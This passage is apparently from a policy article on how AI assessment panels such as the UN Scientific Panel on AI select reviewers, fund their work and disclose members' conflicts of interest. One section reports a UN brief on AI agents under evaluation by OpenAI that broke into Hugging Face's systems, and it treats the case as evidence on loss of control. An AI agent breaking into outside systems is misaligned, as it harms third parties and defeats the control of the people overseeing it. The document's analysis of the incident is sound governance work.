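Ukraine is the clearest case of a panel losing support because of who was selected, since it backed the idea of the panel but abstained over the Russian member. Other governments commented on selection but didn't make their votes depend on it. The European Union's delegate called the members' independence "essential" to the panel's legitimacy, and the UK made a similar point, but both supported the list before the panel had any procedures to show them. Mexico praised the balance of disciplines and regions.

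Some governments were more concerned with what the panel would study. China wanted it to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and institutions) as a "core issue". Even a panel that satisfied every delegate who asked for independence could disappoint China if it wrote mostly about loss of control over AI.

Votes are a crude measure, because a government can support a panel and then ignore its reports. A more useful measure would be how often ministries rely on each assessment in their own policy papers, but nobody appears to have published a count.

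Researchers can judge the science for themselves, and they often know the people on a panel. A scientist who had served on many federal panels over 35 years predicted in The Conversation that committees stacked with like-minded advocates, whether from industry or campaign groups, would quickly lose credibility. He argued that such panels don't win broad support from scientists, which also leaves the resulting policies more open to legal challenge.

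Later events mostly fit his prediction, including the scientists' reply to the US energy secretary's climate report. But those scientists also disagreed with the report's content. The air pollution specialists whose panel the EPA disbanded are a slightly better test, because they objected to the process before they knew the outcome. They could probably guess it, though, and losing their seats gave them a personal reason to object.

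The evidence is thinnest for companies. Many of them comment on the *International AI Safety Report*, but that doesn't show they trust it, because a company may join a review to monitor authors it distrusts. Drummond and colleagues cite earlier research in which industry scientists saw less need than university scientists for government action on risks such as nuclear energy and genetic engineering. If AI companies also prefer reviewers who share their outlook, they will want their own people on the panel, but including company people lowered the public's ratings in the experiments.

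A commissioner can't consider only the public's trust, because a company that distrusts a panel can withhold its unpublished test results. Letting companies comment without giving them seats on the panel seems a sensible compromise, but none of these experiments tested whether the public sees much difference between commenting and having a seat.

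## Can published criteria and declared interests make up for a contested choice?

No way of choosing reviewers has satisfied everyone, so some people would focus less on who appoints them and more on what the appointing body publishes. Readers who can see the criteria, the unsuccessful candidates, and each reviewer's shares and grants can decide how much to discount the result. An official who knows that a reviewer owns shares in an AI company can allow for that when reading the reviewer's comments, and may not much care whether a minister or an academy made the appointment.

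According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, allegations of a conflict can undermine a report even if its panel is competent. These allegations probably do less damage if the panel has already published the interest and explained what it did in response.

A government could publish its reasons for picking the reviewers of a classified chapter without publishing the chapter. Similarly, US export-control rules gave public thresholds for decades, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. De Mooy (2026) gives this example in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, where she discusses pre-release reviews of AI models.

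Critics reply that disclosure reveals influence without limiting it. A minister could pick twenty experts who agree with her and publish declarations showing no conflicts, because agreeing with a minister isn't a financial interest. Even when a declaration reveals a conflict, readers can't tell whether or how much it affected the reviewer's comments.

Politicians can also object to interests that are already public. Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a British public body that funds research, took a role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. Both jobs were public knowledge, but a House of Commons committee still wrote to the government that holding both created "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards existed. The committee could object because the roles were public, but only someone with power over the appointment could act on the objection.

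### What the two international reports publish

A commissioner could publish at least six things about its reviewers. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel each publish some of them.

| What a commissioner could publish | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Selection criteria | General ones for writers, none for governments' nominees | Yes |
| The pool of candidates | No | Only the number of applicants and of their countries |
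| Reasons for choosing each person | No | No, only the criteria that applied to everyone |
| Interests | Names and affiliations | Names, nationalities and short biographies |
| Reviewers' comments and the authors' replies | No | No |
| Dissent | A footnote or appendix, under the 2024 rules | A member's refusal to sign would appear at the end |

The UK government set a higher standard in its 2024 rules, which called for openness about both sources and contributors' interests. A list of affiliations only partly meets that standard, because it shows readers which university employs a professor but not who pays for her laboratory or whether she consults for an AI company.

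*One Expert, Many Seats*, a newsletter article (Kahl, 2026), describes what is on the public record about Yoshua Bengio's interests. In April 2025 the UK government announced a non-competitive £720,000 contract for Mila, the institute Bengio founded, to employ researchers and writers for the report he chairs. Officials prepared the conflict-of-interest assessment that the law required. When a member of the House of Lords asked to see it, a minister replied that the law only requires the government to confirm that the assessment exists.

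Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, and the fund awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government told the Lords that the board has no say over individual grants. It didn't answer a question about what interests the board's members had declared. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, and nobody concealed these roles. He is concerned that each contract or grant is checked on its own, so perhaps nobody considers how one person's roles affect each other. A single public page listing each contributor's posts, funders and grants would help and would cost very little.

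Of the six items in the table, the comments and replies would probably help readers most. Readers could use them to check what a reviewer asked the authors to change, whereas a declaration lists only what might have biased the reviewer.

### Four ways to handle declarations

International bodies differ considerably in how much they publish. Tucker and colleagues place three of them on a scale, from the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, to the IPCC. The table also includes the UN panel.

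| Body | Where declarations go | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | To the agency | Each expert's form, in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | To WHO staff, before a meeting | Disclosures of members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | To a standing committee | The policy, but not the forms |
| UN AI panel | To the UN, at nomination and whenever interests change | Names and biographies, but no declarations |

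People may be franker on a form that only a committee will read, which is a real argument for confidentiality. The IPCC (2024) asks whether a conflict could lead "a reasonable person" to question or dismiss its work, and treats a declared interest as something to evaluate rather than as proof of a conflict. Its policy covers the IPCC's leaders and main authors but not the experts who sign up to comment on drafts, though readers can see those experts' comments.

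If a government doesn't disclose its reviewers' ties, someone else may reveal them. In *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010), Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported that experts who helped the WHO prepare guidance on pandemic flu had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from it. The WHO had not publicly disclosed these ties. Cohen and Carter didn't show that the money had changed the guidance, but by then the WHO was answering questions about secrecy as well as flu.

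The UN panel's disclosure rule grew stricter in at least one respect during the negotiations. A June 2025 draft only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest, and the next draft, later that month, required them to (United Nations, 2025). But the first draft's reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts was dropped. The final resolution covers interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", so a candidate might decide that they needn't disclose a tie that merely looks bad.

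The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations of interest. In July 2026 the UN Scientific Panel on AI's website had pages for the panel's members, timeline and resources, but none for the members' interests.

### The Umeå criticism

Tucker and colleagues, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in July 2026 that the UN panel hadn't shown how it stays independent of either industry or states.

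The most specific complaint from Tucker and colleagues is about money. The panel names its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. The panel doesn't give the amounts, say how much was cash and how much was in-kind help, or state any conditions. It also publishes no declarations of individual members' interests. They add that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

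They have a good case on the funding, because the UN General Assembly asked for voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". Readers might reasonably expect that to include the amounts, which matter because a government that pays for half the staff has much more potential influence than one that paid for one trip to Madrid.

They also object that the report presents a consensus and acknowledges disagreement only by noting that "no member endorses every point". Bengio had told the General Assembly that every member signed off on the report. Both statements can be true, but they don't show which findings some members doubted. The panel hasn't published a method for settling such disagreements or a threshold for consensus.

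A further complaint is that the panel relies heavily on AI developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, despite warning that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, and doesn't explain how it corrects for this. Another is that it gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause, without explaining how it ranked them. Any panel would find it difficult to avoid relying on developers, since so much of the evidence comes from them, but this panel could still mark which findings depend on their evidence.

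Tucker and colleagues address the first three of their five proposals to the panel and the other two to member states and the UN's staff.

1. Publish the method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching conclusions when members disagree.
2. Publish records of how the panel wrote the report, including meeting summaries, evidence submissions and replies to experts' comments.
3. Present competing scientific views where no consensus exists, and state how strong the evidence is for each.
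4. Publish full declarations for every member and the amounts and conditions of all funding, and set up a standing committee on conflicts with rules on when members must stand aside.
5. Pool the donations so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy aims.

Tucker and colleagues accept that disclosure alone is insufficient, so the fourth proposal goes beyond openness. It is the most useful of the five because declarations have some consequence if the committee can tell a member to leave the room. The second could backfire if the records were too detailed, since a member from a company or an authoritarian state may speak less freely when her employer or government can read what she said. Summaries that don't name speakers would mostly avoid this problem.

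One of the five critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The article discloses her role, which seems unlikely to have made her hostile to the panel. The same note names the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation as funders of the researchers' laboratory but gives no amounts, which is roughly what they criticise the panel for doing. A short article hardly needs the same disclosures as a UN assessment, but the omission shows how easily people name funders without saying how much they gave.

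### What has happened since July

The panel doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Tucker and colleagues or published its members' declarations of interests. In September it released a short report about one company, which made the question of members' interests more pressing.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced this brief. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping the agents did not show that people can reliably control them. The brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable systems, which partly meets the third proposal. The announcement calls the members "independent experts" and doesn't mention their interests.

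Those interests include jobs at companies that stand to gain or lose from OpenAI's success. CTV News's list of members includes Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a researcher at Microsoft, and Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google competes with it. There is no sign that either member influenced the brief improperly, but the public can't tell whether they helped write it, commented on it or recused themselves. According to Oweke, such briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports.

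Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a company's funder is usually weaker than a job at the company, but how much weaker depends on the sums and dates, which an itemised declaration would list.

The UN may have known about at least some of the conflicts. Kahl writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal (standing aside from a subject). If that is right, the UN did much of the difficult work but got little credit for it because it published neither the conflicts nor the remedies.

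### The US rules on peer review

The US government has had detailed rules on choosing reviewers since December 2004, when the White House Office of Management and Budget issued its *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review*. The bulletin covers important scientific documents that federal agencies publish, with stricter requirements for "highly influential" assessments, such as those that could have an effect of more than $500 million in a year.

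For those assessments, agencies have to apply four tests:

- **Expertise:** reviewers need the relevant knowledge and experience, from several disciplines if necessary.
- **Balance:** the group should fairly represent the relevant scientific and technical perspectives.
- **Independence:** reviewers can't have helped produce the document, and the agency's own scientists normally can't review it.
- **Conflict of interest:** agencies must adopt or adapt the National Academies' policy for outside reviewers. If the science bears on a regulation, they must also look at reviewers' financial ties to the regulated companies, to other interested parties and to the agency itself.

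Agencies also have to "consider" asking the public and scientific societies to nominate reviewers. If an agency decides not to ask, outsiders can only propose names unsolicited. The bulletin discourages agencies from using the same reviewer repeatedly, which would be a useful rule for AI, where the same names keep appearing.

After the review, the agency publishes the reviewers' names, their report and its own written response. It can publish individual comments without attributing them, so reviewers keep some privacy while readers see the arguments. Neither international AI assessment publishes as much.

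An early version of the bulletin alarmed scientists because it seemed to treat an agency research grant as a reason to doubt a reviewer's independence. The final version took the opposite position on grants won in open, peer-reviewed competition. Thirteen years later, Scott Pruitt's ban on grant holders at the Environmental Protection Agency revived the idea the budget office had dropped.

The bulletin's main weakness is that the agency usually picks the reviewers and also judges whether they meet the bulletin's criteria. The bulletin creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. It also exempts some national security material, and that exemption could cover much of the best evidence on AI and cyberattacks.

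President Trump's May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, left the bulletin in place and added broader demands. Science that agencies use should be reproducible, transparent about its uncertainties, "subject to unbiased peer review" and "without conflicts of interest", among other things. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential findings, with some exceptions. The order also revoked the Biden administration's changes to agencies' scientific integrity policies and put a senior appointee chosen by each agency head in charge of handling alleged violations.

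The demands about data are mostly sensible. But the order has a political appointee decide whether the agency's science meets them, which does little to reassure anyone who distrusts the agency. Two months after Trump signed it, the Energy Department published the climate report by five authors the energy secretary had picked.

### What readers do with a declared conflict

Experiments on whether disclosure raises or lowers trust have had mixed results. They come from medicine, finance and psychology rather than AI, and most concern advice from one person or one study rather than a panel.

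Doctors seem to take notice of declared funding. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and varied the quality of the trial and the stated funder. The 269 who replied were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded its trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. They marked down good trials as well as poor ones, so disclosure reduced their trust but didn't help them tell which trials deserved less of it.

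Scientific reviewers may react less to declared interests. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues, describes a trial with 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal. Some reviewers saw the authors' declared conflicts and others didn't, and the two groups rated the papers' quality about the same. The reviewers who saw the conflicts may have judged the work on its merits, or they may not have known how to adjust for a conflict.

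Disclosure can even raise trust. Sunita Sah, Prashant Malaviya and Debora Thompson found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (2018) that people who read a blog post quickly could take a declared conflict as a sign that the writer was an expert. A minister skimming a list of reviewers might likewise take "adviser to three AI companies" as a sign of expertise.

Disclosing an interest may also change the advice people give. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it. Guessers who were told about the incentive allowed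 for it, but not by enough, and earned less than those who weren't told.

Unlike someone making a single guess about a jar, a reviewer has a reputation to protect, and other reviewers can contradict an exaggerated claim. But a company employee might still push harder for his employer's view if he thinks everyone has already discounted it.

In another set of experiments, *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. This is encouraging when the reviewers are professors, who can turn down consulting work before joining a panel, but less relevant when a reviewer's whole career is at an AI company.

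### Reviewers who work for AI companies

Some of the people who know frontier systems best work for the companies that build them, so a commissioner has to decide what role, if any, to give them, as well as what to publish about them. Professors aren't a complete alternative. Oweke notes that industry funds much AI research and that this favours commercial uses over the study of effects on society. He also mentions accusations that some companies have suppressed their employees' unfavourable research. Such accusations make it harder to rely on a promise that an employee serves in a personal capacity.

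Excluding company employees, as the EU does for its panel, is the easiest rule to check, but it also excludes people who have watched a model fail a safety test and know which published results to doubt. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because confidentiality agreements stop many employees from sharing what they know. Former employees can supply some of this knowledge, but it goes out of date quickly. They may also still own shares worth far more than a year's salary, and a rule that covers only current jobs would not exclude them.

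A quota for company employees keeps some current knowledge on the panel and limits their share of the votes. Evidence from drug committees suggests that two or three company employees on a panel of twenty would rarely change the result. But two or three people can't know every leading developer's systems, and their employers' rivals may resent them for seeing the drafts first.

Recusal preserves more general expertise, since a member stands aside only where she has a conflict. It works well for narrow questions. Someone from Google DeepMind can leave the room while the panel discusses a Google model, although the panel then loses her when she knows most. But recusal works badly for a finding that affects the whole industry, such as whether developers' own safety tests are reliable, because everyone from an AI company would have to leave, along with many of the professors those companies fund.

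The remaining option is to let people from companies inform the reviewers without becoming reviewers. The WHO's cancer agency has a formal role for this, the "invited specialist", for people who have essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest. They can join the discussion but can't help decide whether a substance causes cancer. The companies that comment on the International AI Safety Report have a similar but less formal role.

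Taking written comments from companies probably preserves the most knowledge while giving them the least influence. The main drawback is that a company can choose what to volunteer, and the authors may not know enough to ask about the rest. A specialist who attends the discussion can at least answer follow-up questions, which a company that sends written comments may avoid.

It also needs more openness than the International AI Safety Report currently offers. If a company asks the writers to soften a sentence about its safeguards and they agree, the change doesn't appear in any vote or dissent. Publishing the comments would fix this for most chapters. For comments that reveal how to carry out an attack or contain a company's secrets, the secretariat could instead publish a short log of each company's requests and the writers' decisions.
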